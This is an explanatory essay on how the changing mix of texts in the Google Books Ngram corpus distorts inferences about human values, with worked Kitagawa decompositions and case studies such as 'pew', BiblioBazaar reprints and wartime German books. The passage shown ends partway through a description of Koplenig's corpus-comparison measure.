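# Inferring human values from text: how the make-up of a corpus distorts the result

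## What it means to read values from word counts

Much of the evidence about what people valued in the past is text. Systematic opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so any comparison of how much Americans cared about duty in 1850 and in 1990 has to rely on what they wrote. Since about 2010, psychologists and other social scientists have used computers to count words in millions of scanned books. They treat a rise or fall in a word's use as a sign that the thing it names came to matter more or less. If "duty" becomes rarer over two centuries, for example, they conclude that people came to care less about duty.

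The method is cheap and reaches back much further than any survey, but the counts also depend on which books somebody collected. The word "duty" can become rarer in a library's books because the library has started buying chemistry textbooks, even if nobody's sense of duty has changed. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots) on enormous text collections whose make-up also shapes the resulting models.

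### Counting words

A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for counting, study or training. Each occurrence of a word in it is a token, so "the more the merrier" has four tokens, two of them "the". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a single word is a 1-gram and "stock market" is a 2-gram.

Raw counts are little use for comparing years, because far more books came out in 1990 than in 1850. Researchers therefore use relative frequency, which is the number of times a word occurs in a year divided by the total number of tokens from that year. *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books* (Michel, Shen et al., 2011) gives the standard example. Its corpus holds 386,434,758 words from 1861, the year the American Civil War began, and "slavery" accounts for 21,460 of them, or about 55.5 occurrences per million words.

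Dividing a word's count by the total number of words in the corpus for that year corrects for differences in the size of each year's output. Google, which runs the best-known tool for such counts, says the larger number of modern books would skew the results without this correction. But two years with the same number of words can still differ in composition, meaning the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of text, and dividing by the total doesn't correct for that.

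### The Google Books data

Nearly all the disputes over reading values from books concern one source, the Google Books Ngram data. By the time Michel and colleagues wrote, Google had scanned over 15 million books, about 12% of all those ever published. Most came from more than 40 university libraries and the rest from publishers. The team left out periodicals and kept 5,195,769 books, choosing those with the most legible scans and the best metadata (information about each text, such as its author, date, genre and source). These books contain over 500 billion words, 361 billion of them English. The corpus is weighted heavily towards recent years, with about 60 million words for 1800, 1.4 billion for 1900 and 8 billion for 2000.

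The paper appeared online in *Science* on 16 December 2010, and its authors named the field "culturomics". A free website, the Ngram Viewer, came out with the paper, along with a file of counts that anyone could download. The website graphs any word's frequency over time. At the launch, Harvard Gazette's *cultural genome* (2010) reported that the authors believed no data release in the humanities had ever been larger.

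Google has replaced the data several times since. *Syntactic Annotations for the Google Books Ngram Corpus* (Lin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) describes a second edition of 8,116,746 books, over 6% of all books ever published, with 468 billion English tokens and labels for parts of speech. Besides adding books, the team had improved the scanning software and the metadata and changed the rules for cutting text into n-grams, so the same query can produce a somewhat different curve in each edition. Google generated a third edition in February 2020, with data up to 2019. According to *Who you are or what you have*, a study of how writers refer to people with disabilities, its English part holds just under two trillion words, more than four times the 2012 total. Google added a further dataset in July 2024 and now says it releases the current corpus quarterly. The older editions remain available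 by name, which matters to anyone trying to repeat a published result.

Copyright law prevented the team from releasing the books, so researchers get counts without the texts. The public data also include only n-grams above a threshold, which Michel and colleagues give as 40 occurrences in the corpus and Google's page gives as 40 books. A phrase whose graph stays at zero may therefore still have appeared in print a few dozen times.

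The more serious limit is that the public files contain no metadata about individual books. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2020), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, a critique first published in 2015, attribute this to copyright as well. Users can choose a language, separate American from British books, and restrict a search to English books that a library or publisher labelled as fiction, but they can't separate other kinds of book. Someone who sees a word become more common after 1970 has no direct way to find out whether the increase came from memoirs or management manuals.

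### Two claims about values

The data have nonetheless attracted a lot of research. Solovyev (2024), in *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution*, puts the number of publications that mention them above 5,000. Some chart changing attitudes to women, and one well-known study reported a decline in the use of words for virtues, but individualism has perhaps drawn the most attention.

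In *The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000*, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield (2013) used the counts to test her theory that rural life favours obligation, obedience and religion, while urban life favours choice, possessions and attention to the self. The United States was 93.9% rural in 1800 and 79% urban in 2000. If the theory is right, words for the rural values should have become less common in American books over those two centuries, and words for the urban values more common.

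The main test pair was "obliged" and "choose". Greenfield wanted words common enough to give a steady frequency curve and narrow enough in meaning to indicate one value, and so preferred "choose" to "want" and "obliged" to "must". In about 1,160,000 American books, "obliged" became less frequent and "choose" more frequent, and the two curves crossed around 1930. When Greenfield repeated the test with synonyms, "duty" dropped to less than a third of its initial level and "decision" rose fivefold. The pattern was the same in about 350,000 British books. Greenfield concludes that word frequencies "reflect what is prioritized by a population".

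Checking synonyms makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one word, and checking British books makes it unlikely that it is a quirk of one country. But both collections came from the same scanning project, and neither check helps if their make-up changed in the same way. Suppose religious books made up a large share of what survives from 1800 and a small share of what survives from 2000. "Duty", "obedience" and "pray" could then all become less common in both collections.

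Evidence from outside books gives the trend some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs* summarises a later study that used baby names and family structure as well as word counts, and also found individualism rising over the last 150 years. The study linked the rise to the growth of white-collar work and found no systematic link with urbanisation, so the trend may be real but Greenfield's explanation of it may be wrong.

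The second claim is based on pronoun use in American books. The psychologists Jean Twenge, Keith Campbell and Brittany Gentile found that "I" and "me" rose by 42% between 1960 and 2008, while "we" and "us" fell by 10%. In San Diego State University's *Study Tracks Rise of Feminine Pronouns* (2012), Twenge took these figures to suggest that American culture had become "more self-focused and individualistic". The argument is based on comparisons between countries, in which people in more collectivist cultures use "we" and "us" more often.

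How striking the figures look depends on what they are compared with. Relative to "we" and "us", the use of "I" and "me" rose by nearly 60%. But "you" quadrupled over the same years, so relative to "you", the use of "I" and "me" fell to little more than a third of its earlier level. The starting date also matters. *It's all about who?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, compared singular with plural pronouns over a longer period and found the changes between 1900 and 1960 "at least as striking" as those since, which fits poorly with the idea that individualism took off in the 1960s.

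In a KPBS radio interview, *What Pronoun Usage In Books Says About Cultural Shifts*, Twenge attributed much of the rise of "you" to self-help books, but added that the team had not been able to prove this. If that is right, "you" could have quadrupled without any change in how novelists or historians wrote. A boom in self-help may itself be a cultural change, but the number of self-help books people wrote and bought would be more direct evidence of it than the pronoun.

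*Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008* (Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, 2012), a companion study by the same three authors, is more explicit about its assumptions. Paid online participants listed and rated words that express individualism, such as "unique" and "self", and words that express communal feeling, such as "community" and "family". The top 20 individualistic words rose from 960 to 1,150 per million, and the top 20 communal words rose from 1,210 to 1,330. The researchers concede that much of the rise in individualistic words is probably due to present-day participants thinking of words in current use. Taken alone, the individualistic words rose by about three standard deviations, but the researchers suggest that the true rise may be closer to half a standard deviation.

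### The four premises

Both claims move from a count to a statement about what people cared about. That move needs four premises:

1. The collection samples texts in the same way over time.
2. Its texts stand for the target population, meaning the people whose values the study claims to describe.
3. The frequency of a word tracks salience, meaning how much people write about a subject, whether or not they approve of it.
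4. Salience tracks what people value.

Premise 1 requires only that the sample's bias stay constant over time, not that the sample be random or fair. A corpus that was nine-tenths law books in every decade would still show an accurate trend for that kind of corpus. Twenge and colleagues rely on this. They grant that Google's books are probably not a random selection, but assume that the selection did not vary from year to year in a way connected with the words they were counting. Greenfield stopped at the year 2000 for a similar reason, because Google selected books somewhat differently after that. A constant method does not guarantee a constant mix, though, because the libraries that supplied the books may have been buying different things in 1990 than in 1850. Pechenick and colleagues found that earlier broad studies of the data appeared to assume consistent sampling, and argue that researchers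 should not assume it for the twentieth century.

Premise 2 becomes a problem when one asks which population a study is about. Twenge and colleagues suggest that books might reflect a culture by carrying their authors' views, following publishers' guesses about what readers will buy, and imitating the way ordinary people talk. These involve three different populations, and only the last comes close to "Americans". The corpus also holds, in principle, one copy of each book, so a bestseller has no more weight than a monograph of the same length that almost nobody read. The gap between what books contain and what readers think can be extreme under a dictatorship. Michel and colleagues found the full name of the Jewish painter Marc Chagall only once in their German books from 1936 to 1944, which is good evidence of Nazi censorship but not of what German readers thought of Chagall.

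Researchers know about this weakness but continue to use the data. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, a methods paper that tests its advice on religious terms, acknowledges that print culture may not always represent culture as a whole. *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs*, a recent study of the values in wildfire plans, uses Ngram frequencies to represent the "general cultural zeitgeist", while noting that academic texts are overrepresented in them.

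Premise 3 can fail when people change the words they use for something without losing interest in it. "The Great War" became rarer after 1941 because people had begun to call it "World War I". As Michel and colleagues point out, they had not lost interest in the war. Scanning errors can have a similar effect. Google's early software often misread the long "s" of old type as an "f" and recorded "best" as "beft", so the 2009 edition undercounts "best" in books from before the nineteenth century.

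The word "slavery" is also a counterexample to premise 4. Its use peaked during the Civil War and again during the civil rights movement, but nobody would infer that Americans valued slavery more in those years. People write about what they fear, miss or fight over as readily as about what they value. Solovyev cites a finding that the word "family" became more frequent while the number of divorces was also rising, and comments that the increase shows only that people were talking about families more. Twenge similarly acknowledged in the KPBS interview that people in physical or emotional pain also use "I" and "me" more.

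If premise 1 or premise 2 fails, the resulting trend is an artifact. Word counts change because the collection changed, or because its writers no longer resemble the people they are supposed to represent, and the counts would have changed even if no one's values had. If premise 3 or premise 4 fails, writers really did change what they wrote, but the researcher misread the change. A better sample can remove an artifact but cannot correct a misreading, because it does not show what a word meant to the people who used it.

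The same premises apply to language models. A model learns to predict words from a pretraining corpus, which for most models consists largely of web pages, and the patterns it learns depend on what that corpus contains and in what proportions. Anyone who treats the corpus as a record of human values assumes that its writers represent humanity, which is premise 2 on a very large scale, and that they write most often about what they value most. Premise 1 matters when researchers test a model at two dates to look for value drift, a change over time in the values it expresses or acts on. If they use different questions the second time, the answers may differ for that reason alone.

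## How a change in the mix of texts moves a word's frequency

A word's relative frequency in a corpus is the average of its frequencies in each kind of text, weighted by each kind's share of the corpus. As chemistry textbooks, where "duty" is rare, make up a larger share, the word's overall frequency falls towards its frequency in the textbooks.

Demographers face the same problem with death rates. A town with many old people has a high death rate even if its residents are healthy for their age. The method demographers developed applies directly to words, because a word's frequency is the share of tokens that are that word, just as a death rate is the share of residents who die in a given year.

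### Splitting a change into two parts

Let w_g(t) be the share of the corpus's tokens in year t that come from kind of text g, and let p_g(t) be the word's rate within that kind. The overall frequency is

F(t) = Σ w_g(t) × p_g(t)

where Σ means "add up over every kind of text". The shares always sum to 1.

To compare two years, imagine changing the shares and the rates one after the other. If the shares change first, they do so at the old rates, and each kind of text contributes (w_g(2) − w_g(1)) × p_g(1). If the rates have already changed, the contribution is (w_g(2) − w_g(1)) × p_g(2). Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two. Treating the rates in the same way splits the whole change, F(2) − F(1), into two parts that add up exactly:

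Composition effect = Σ (w_g(2) − w_g(1)) × ½(p_g(1) + p_g(2))

Within-group change = Σ ½(w_g(1) + w_g(2)) × (p_g(2) − p_g(1))

The composition effect is the change in each kind of text's share of the corpus times the word's average rate in that kind, summed over all kinds. The within-group change is the change in the word's rate in each kind times that kind's average share, also summed over all kinds.

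Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this split in 1955, but the underlying idea was over a century old. According to Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, the actuary Neison proposed in 1844 to recalculate each district's average age at death as if the district had the age structure of the metropolis. That approach makes one population the standard for the other. Kitagawa used the average of the two populations' age structures, which treats them symmetrically.

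### A worked example

Suppose a virtue word occurs 100 times per million words in general books and 10 times per million in scientific ones, and scientific books grow from 20% to 60% of the corpus. Such a shift is plausible, because Pechenick and colleagues showed that scientific texts took up a growing part of Google's English books during the twentieth century.

| | First year | Later year, usage unchanged | Later year, usage up 10% |
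|---|---|---|---|
| Share of general books | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of scientific books | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Rate in general books (per million) | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Rate in scientific books (per million) | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Overall rate (per million) | 82 | 46 | 50.6 |

With usage unchanged in both kinds of book, the word's overall rate falls from 82 to 46, a drop of 44%. Even if usage rises by 10% in both kinds, the overall rate falls to 50.6.

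In that last case the total change is −31.4. General books lose 40 percentage points of share at an average rate of 105, which contributes −42. Scientific books gain 40 points at an average rate of 10.5, which contributes +4.2. The composition effect is therefore −37.8. The within-group change is 0.6 × 10 for general books plus 0.4 × 1 for scientific ones, or +6.4.

This result depends partly on the decision to average. Kitagawa also devised a three-part version, which adds a term for the interaction between shares and rates (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*). In the example, the new shares at the old rates account for −36 and the new rates at the old shares for +8.2. The remaining −3.6 arises because the word gained most in general books, whose share was falling. The two-part version gives half of that −3.6 to each side. The choice of version can matter when the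 two parts are close in size, but here the change in mix has a much larger effect than the change in rates in both versions.

When there are only two kinds of text, the composition effect is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the average rates, here 0.4 × (10.5 − 105) = −37.8. If a word is equally common in every kind of text, a change in the mix therefore does not affect its frequency. Words for values are rarely spread so evenly, since they are much more common in sermons and novels than in laboratory reports.

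### Simpson's paradox

A word that becomes more common in every kind of text but less common overall is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines this as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. In one of its examples, from the early months of Covid-19, the proportion of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. Both can be true only because the two countries' cases had a different mix of ages.

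The table's unchanged-usage column shows a related case, in which the total has a trend but none of the parts do. The statistician Udny Yule described it in 1903, under a heading about the fallacies that come from "the mixing of distinct records".

Neither case can occur if the shares stay the same. The encyclopedia also cites simulations suggesting that full reversals are uncommon, with a probability of at most about 3%. That figure may not apply to a corpus, because the simulations draw their numbers at random, whereas the shares of a corpus may drift in one direction for a century. A change in the mix can also mislead people without reversing a trend, by making a real decline look twice as large or hiding half of a real increase.

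### "Pew", and why dividing by the total is not enough

Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?*, a reply to a magazine article on the supposed death of religious language, gives the counts for "pew" in Google's books. Books from 1900 contain the word 16,819 times in 7.52 billion tokens. Books from 2000 contain it 27,767 times in 26.88 billion. Its rate therefore fell from about 2.24 per million to 1.03, a drop of more than half, while the number of times it appeared in print rose by 65%. (The post prints the 1900 rate as 2.97 and elsewhere uses 1.97, but neither figure matches its own counts.)

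Growth in a corpus can't by itself lower a word's frequency, though the post suggests that it tends to. The frequency falls when the added text uses the word less. The corpus grew about 3.6-fold between 1900 and 2000. If every kind of text had grown 3.6-fold with its usage unchanged, the number of "pews" would also have grown 3.6-fold, and the rate would have stayed at 2.24 per million. But the corpus for 2000 has 19.36 billion more tokens than the corpus for 1900 and only 10,948 more "pews", as if the added text used the word 0.57 times per million.

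Google corrects for the growth of publishing by dividing a word's count by each year's output. This is therefore enough only if every kind of text grows at the same pace. If the corpus in the worked example grows from 10 million tokens to 40 million and usage stays the same, the virtue word's count rises from 820 to 1,840, but its rate still falls from 82 to 46 per million tokens.

The mix of books also changes in Google's English One Million dataset, from 2009, even though its later years are about the same size. The dataset includes no more than about 6,000 books from any year, so that modern years don't outweigh earlier ones. Google chose the books at random within each year, and notes that the sample therefore has more computer books in 2000 than in 1980.

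Most of the distinct "words" in Google's data are letters misread in scanning, typing errors and strings of digits. Language Log leaves open whether these make up a growing share of the tokens, but if they do, they lower the relative frequency of "pew" just as adding more chemistry textbooks would.

The fall in "pew" therefore has several possible explanations, all compatible with the two totals. The corpus may contain more books that never mention churches. Novelists and memoirists may have set fewer scenes in churches. Or, as one commenter on the post suggested, many of the newer evangelical megachurches may have nothing people would call a pew, in which case the word could decline while churchgoing held steady.

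### When nobody knows the shares

Kitagawa's method would show how much of the fall came from the mix, but it requires each kind of text's share of the corpus and the word's rate within it. Google's public files give only the overall rate. That rate would have dropped from 82 to 46 per million if scientific books had grown from 20% to 60% of the corpus and the word's rate within each kind of text had not changed. The graph would be identical if the shares had stayed at 80% general and 20% scientific and the word's rate in general books had fallen from 100 per million to 55.

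The problem affects even results that seemed secure. Koplenig (2015), in *The Impact of Lacking Metadata*, reconstructed the composition of Google's German books around the Second World War and re-examined the original Google Books paper's evidence of Nazi censorship. Koplenig concluded that without proper metadata it is unclear whether the results reflect censorship. So the near-absence of Marc Chagall's name from German books of the period is weaker evidence of censorship than it looks.

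A decomposition would not need the copyrighted books. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only group proportions and rates, so it can be applied to data whose individual records must stay confidential. A yearly table of token totals and word counts for 20 or 30 broad kinds of book would be enough.

Without such a table, researchers can still set bounds, because the overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates for the individual kinds of text. Suppose a researcher has labelled only the books from the first year, and finds rates of 100 and 10 for the two kinds. If usage within each kind stays the same and no new kind appears, the overall rate will stay between 10 and 100 however the mix changes. A later rate of 5 would therefore show that usage had fallen in at least one kind, provided no new kind had appeared. A later rate of 50.6 could result from a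 change in the mix alone, so it would not show whether usage had changed.

These bounds are more useful for some words than for others. If a word's rate was between 60 and 100 per million in every kind of text, a fall to 46 overall would mean that usage had dropped by at least 14 per million, averaged over the later mix. For "pew" the lower bound is practically zero, since plenty of books never mention a church, so even a large fall in its frequency can't by itself rule out a change in the mix. The bounds are widest for the words most closely tied to one kind of writing, which are often the ones that interest students of values.

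Even a rough estimate of the later shares helps a good deal. With starting rates of 100 and 10 per million, unchanged usage would put the overall rate at 100 minus 0.9 for every percentage point of scientific text, which comes to 50.6 when the scientific share is about 55%. If library catalogues suggested that the true share was between 30% and 45%, usage must have fallen, by between 9 and 22 per million. If they suggested 45% to 65%, even the direction of the change would be uncertain.

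This also depends on how one divides up the texts. Keiding and Clayton retell an example published in 1882 by the Danish statistician Westergaard, who compared the number of deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected from the general population. There were 341 deaths. National death rates, adjusted for age, predicted 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where people died younger, and separate rates for the capital, the provincial towns and the countryside predicted 392, so by that standard doctors were doing rather well. Westergaard advised subdividing until further subdivision no longer changes the result.

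"General books" in the worked example is a very coarse category. If cookbooks replaced sermons within it, the formula would show a fall in usage, even though preachers and cooks were writing just as before. A within-group change can therefore still include mix effects from subgroups that the chosen categories don't separate.

A larger corpus doesn't help either. Statistical tests assume a random sample, and Koplenig (2016), in *Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora*, argues that no statistical method can compensate for a non-random corpus. With billions of tokens, almost any difference will pass a significance test, including differences that come entirely from the mix of texts.

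### Is the mix itself part of the culture?

If a society writes fewer sermons and more chemistry textbooks, that is a fact about its culture, and arguably a more important one than how often preachers use a particular word. Researchers who treat the composition effect as a nuisance and subtract it may therefore be discarding what they wanted to study.

*About text frequencies in historical linguistics* (Szmrecsanyi, 2015) examines the choice between "the Seneschal's brother" and "the brother of the Seneschal" in British news and letters from 1650 to 1999. The form with 's made up 31% of cases in the late seventeenth century, 11% in the early nineteenth and 38% in the late twentieth. English writers prefer the 's form for people and other living things, and over this period news writers turned from individuals to institutions and other inanimate subjects. A statistical model that was given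 only the type of owner, and not the date, reproduced a good part of the decline. It predicted none of the recovery, which came largely from a real change in usage, as writers became more willing to use 's with places, times and organisations.

Szmrecsanyi compares the decline to a smoke detector going off because the air around it has changed, not the detector. That is the right way to look at it in a study of grammar, but a historian of journalism might find the move away from individuals the most interesting result in the data. So the objection is partly sound, because a change in what people write about is real, and a study of what people write about should count it.

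But the share of each kind of text in a corpus depends on both how much of it a society produces and how much of it the collector obtains. Imagine a country where scientific books make up 20% of everything published, year after year. At first the collector acquires 5% of each kind of book. Later the collector still gets 5% of the general books but 30% of the scientific ones, perhaps because a new supplier has joined. Scientific books now make up 60% of the corpus, and the virtue word falls from 82 to 46 per million. The objection doesn't apply in this case, because the mix changed only in what the collector acquired.

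Suppose instead that the collector's habits were constant and the country really did publish more science. The fall from 82 to 46 then supports the claim that a smaller share of published text was about virtue, but not that people cared less about virtue. General books used the word as often as ever, and if total output had grown fourfold, as in the earlier example, the word would have appeared in print more than twice as many times. Scientific publishing can grow because a government funds more research, regardless of what its citizens value.

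A defender of the objection could reply that people turned to science because they had lost interest in moral and religious writing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and if it is true, holding the mix of texts fixed would remove part of the effect one is trying to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case in medicine. Birth control pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would miss part of the pill's net effect, because the pill also affects the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy. But one should hold fixed a factor that the treatment can't alter, such as a patient's sex. The encyclopedia stresses that the statistics alone can't distinguish the two situations, since the same figures fit both.

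A researcher who wants to treat the mix of texts as evidence about values needs an argument that changing values caused it, and needs to know that the collector did not. Methods that use only the texts are of limited help in ruling out the collector. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) presents a way to adjust a word's trend for the rise and fall of the topics it belongs to, and the method accounts for a considerable part of the changes in noun frequency across two centuries. But, as the paper indicates, the adjustment removes the effects of real topic shifts and uneven sampling without separating them. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a record of what was published that does not depend on the collector, such as a national bibliography.

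For now, Koplenig advises describing any result as change "as it is represented in the Google Ngram data". That wording is accurate, but a result described that way is no longer a claim about people, which is what made the counts interesting.

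## How texts get into a collection

Before a book's words can be counted, a publisher has to print it, a library has to buy it, and a copy has to survive until somebody scans it. Software then checks the quality of the scan and of the catalogue record, and the date in that record determines the year its words are counted under. Some kinds of book are more likely than others to get through each step, so the mix of texts in a corpus can change even if publishers keep printing the same mix.

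### From print to dataset

Let N_g(t) be the number of words of kind g that publishers bring out in year t, counting each title once. Let r_g(t) be the fraction of those words that end up in the corpus. This fraction is the product of the chances at each step: that a library buys the book, that the copy survives, that somebody scans it, and that the scan passes the quality check. The share of the corpus that comes from kind g is then

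w_g(t) = N_g(t) × r_g(t) / Σ N_k(t) × r_k(t)

where the sum runs over every kind of text k. If r is the same for every kind, it cancels out and the corpus has the same mix as publishing. If some kinds have a higher r than others but the ratios between them never change, the corpus is biased in the same way every year, which is all that premise 1 requires. Trends go wrong when those ratios change.

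In the first edition of Google's data, the average r was only about 4%. When r is that low, a difference of a few percentage points can substantially change the mix of books. If 6% of scientific books are included but only 3% of novels, the ratio of scientific books to novels is twice as high in the collection as among published books.

Most of the copies came from university libraries, which buy mainly for scholars and students. These libraries probably held a physics monograph that sold 400 copies, but may not have held a cheap romance that sold 40,000. Pechenick and colleagues consider this a plausible reason scientific texts affect the data so strongly.

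Survival matters most for the oldest books. A commenter on *Biblio bizarre* (Schmidt, 2014), a blog post by the digital historian Ben Schmidt, suspected that popularity did more to get books from 300 years ago into the data than it does for recent books. If so, the early part of a graph reflects what people thought worth keeping, while the late part is closer to everything that university libraries bought, so a trend between them compares different selections of books even if every scan is perfect.

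The quality check, which removed about two-thirds of the scanned books, ignores a book's subject but can still change the mix of subjects. Cheaply printed books are presumably harder for software to read, so if sermons and ballads appeared in cheap editions more often than legal treatises did, they will have failed the check more often.

Some date labels are wrong, and others are right for the edition but not for the text, because a reprint is counted under the year it was reprinted. Translations cause the same problem. Pechenick and colleagues found that "Diederich", a character in Heinrich Mann's German novel *Der Untertan*, was among the names that distinguished English fiction of the 1940s from that of the 1930s, because an English translation came out in the 1940s. A reprint or translation is some evidence that a publisher expected readers to want the book, but poor evidence of what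 people were writing at the time.

### One copy of each book

Like a library, Google's corpus holds one copy of each book, however many people want to read it. A study of readers would need to weight each book by how much people read it. Pechenick and colleagues suggest using book sales, library loans or the number of times people read each page on a Kindle, but concede that Google would find any of these extremely difficult to add.

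Their example of the gap between books and readers is "Frodo", the hero of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The name first appears in Google's English fiction in the mid-1950s, when the novel came out, and then becomes less frequent, apart from a few later spikes, even though the novel gained millions of readers. New readers didn't add to the count, while other novels published in later years increased the total number of words, which reduced the name's share.

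Counting titles also gives prolific authors a great deal of influence. Between 1940 and 1953 the American novelist Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd. In the fiction data from Google's second edition, "Lanny" is more frequent than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. Pechenick and colleagues also ranked words by how much they contributed to the difference between the fiction of the 1930s and the 1940s. "Lanny" came second, behind only a quotation mark, with "Budd" 11th and "Hitler" 13th. Even in the full English data, which include non-fiction, "Lanny" came 49th. Sinclair did have readers, but the counts don't depend on how many.

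A character's name is easy to spot, so no one would conclude that Americans cared more about Lanny Budd than about Hitler, but an author's favourite word is much harder to notice. Suppose one author writes 1% of a year's fiction and uses "duty" 1,000 times per million words, while other novelists use it 100 times per million. That author alone raises the overall rate to 109, a 9% increase. Researchers can't look up whether this has happened, because the public files don't name authors, and Google leaves out rare phrases partly to stop people from working out who wrote what.

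Counting every title once is reasonable if the target population is writers, though it gives more weight to those who write more. It is less suitable for studying readers, because the mix of titles reflects, at best, what publishers expect people to read, and many of those expectations are wrong. Pechenick and colleagues point out that predicting cultural success is often impossible, because people's choices depend so heavily on what others are already reading.

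### Breaks in supply

Libraries usually change their buying habits slowly, but a corpus can gain or lose a whole supplier from one publication year to the next. United States law at the time of the scanning treated books published before 1923 as out of copyright, and the mix of libraries supplying Google changes at that boundary. Schmidt looked for words whose frequency changes abruptly there and found that most medical terms drop, apparently because Harvard's books disappear from the collection.

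The jumps were only a few percentage points, and Schmidt thought nobody should take changes that small seriously in such noisy data anyway. They seem too small to undermine the larger claims about values. Greenfield's series for "duty" spans 1922, but the word's frequency fell to less than a third of its initial level, far more than the loss of one library could explain. A 5% change between 1915 and 1930 would be much weaker evidence of a change in values.

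The break after 2000 is more serious. According to Language Log's *More on trends in the Google ngrams corpus* (2018), the older material consists of scans from research libraries and the newer material of digital files from publishers, with a fairly abrupt change between them. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, tested 14 words that other writers had used as evidence that moral and religious language was dying out, among them "virtue", "decency" and "conscience". When the graphs were extended from 2000 to 2008, all 14 words rose. He doubts that the decade saw a religious revival and attributes the rise to the changing mix of publications.

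This is good evidence that a change in suppliers can greatly alter the moral vocabulary in a corpus. It doesn't show that the earlier decline had the same cause, since libraries supplied the books throughout the twentieth century. But anyone who accepts the decline as a real change in values has to explain why the recovery isn't one. The natural explanation is that the mix of books changed, which could also explain the decline.

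### BiblioBazaar

Much of the trouble in 2008 seems to come from a single company. BiblioBazaar sold editions of out-of-copyright books, printing a copy only when somebody ordered one. Its parent company's president told the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* that it had produced 270,000 titles in 2009. The president counted a title as produced once it had a cover file, a file of the pages and the metadata needed to sell it, even if no copy had been printed.

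Schmidt estimated that BiblioBazaar accounted for almost 45% of the books in Google's 2008 sample. Google's files give the number of books that contain each word, so Schmidt could chart the percentage of books that mention each of three publishers. This percentage is a poor measure of an established press's output. About 35% of the books from 2000 mention Macmillan, but many of them only cite a Macmillan book in a footnote. BiblioBazaar had barely existed before 2008, so other publishers' books had almost no reason to mention it, and nearly every book that contained its name was probably one of its own.

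The reasoning is sound, but the result is a rough estimate that Schmidt read off a graph in a blog post. A few other books may have mentioned the company, which would make the estimate slightly too high. Software may have misread or missed the name in some of the company's editions, which would make it too low. The estimate is a share of books, and the share of words could be higher or lower depending on how long the reprints were. It also applies to only one year in Google's 2009 release of the data.

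Schmidt found that "thou", "thee" and "thy" became about five times as frequent in 2007 and 2008, after centuries of decline, and thought that BiblioBazaar probably caused most of the rise. If reprints supplied 45% of the words and usage in other books stayed the same, the reprints must have used these words about ten times as often as the other books did (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 9.9 ≈ 5). That is believable for a collection heavy in old religious books and poetry. If reprints supplied only 10%, they must have used them about 40 times as often, which is harder to believe. The fivefold rise therefore fits a very large share of reprints, though it can't confirm the exact figure.

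Schmidt's larger worry was that publication was no longer a meaningful standard for including a book. It used to show that somebody thought a text was worth paying to print. Print-on-demand removed most of that cost, and AI has since removed most of the work of writing a book. Schmidt argued that after 2008, small decisions about whether an electronic book counts as existing could change 40% of the corpus.

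### Value studies that run past 2000

Schmidt quickly tested a study's credibility by checking whether it used data from after 2000, and noted that Michel and colleagues had themselves advised against using such data. Greenfield's study, which stops at 2000, and *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, which covers 1900 to 2000, both pass this test.

In the studies by Twenge and colleagues, the figures for pronouns and individualistic words run from 1960 to 2008, so 8 of the 49 years fall after 2000. A comparison of the first year with the last would be especially vulnerable to distortion, because BiblioBazaar affected 2008 more than any other year.

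It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Greenfield's counts suggest that nineteenth-century books used words for individual choice less often than modern ones. If so, reprints of such books would hide part of a rise in individualistic words and are unlikely to have created it. For "I" and "me", the effect depends on what the company reprinted, because first-person novels use these words far more than legal treatises do. The publishers' files that replaced library scans may have had the opposite effect. Ending each series at 2000 would show whether the trend depends on the last eight years, though the long rise in individualistic words may well remain.

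Research on more recent events can't avoid the problem so easily. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* (2024) uses the data to look for changes in moral and authoritarian values after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It describes the shifting composition of Google's sample as perhaps the most significant challenge to inferring cultural trends. The study therefore compares several corpora, including one limited to fiction, where the share of non-fiction can't affect the counts. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives less protection against a change in the suppliers of fiction or against reprinted Victorian novels.

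### Swiss books in wartime German

A break in the supply of books can affect a finding that seems secure, as in the German data from the Second World War. Michel and colleagues inferred Nazi censorship from the near-disappearance of names such as Marc Chagall's from German books. This inference depends on the assumption that the books from 1940 came from much the same places as those from 1930, so that a missing name means somebody removed it or was afraid to print it.

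The linguist Alexander Koplenig tested that assumption without a list of the books, by working out from the words what kind of books they must have been. The method, which Koplenig adapted from the linguist Adam Kilgarriff, compares the corpus at two dates. It first draws a random sample of a million tokens from each, so that growth in the corpus doesn't distort the result. It then pools the samples and calculates how often each word would occur in each one if nothing had changed. With o for the observed count and e for the expected count, a word's contribution to the difference is

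(o − e)² / e

Suppose a word occurs 30 times in the earlier sample and 90 times in the later one. The expected count is 60 in both, so the word contributes 30²/60 = 15 in each. Adding up the contributions of all words, dividing by the size of the pooled sample and taking the square root gives a number between 0, for identical samples, and 1. In 1,000 simulated comparisons, this number had a correlation of 0.9996 with the measure that Pechenick and colleagues used to rank "Lanny".

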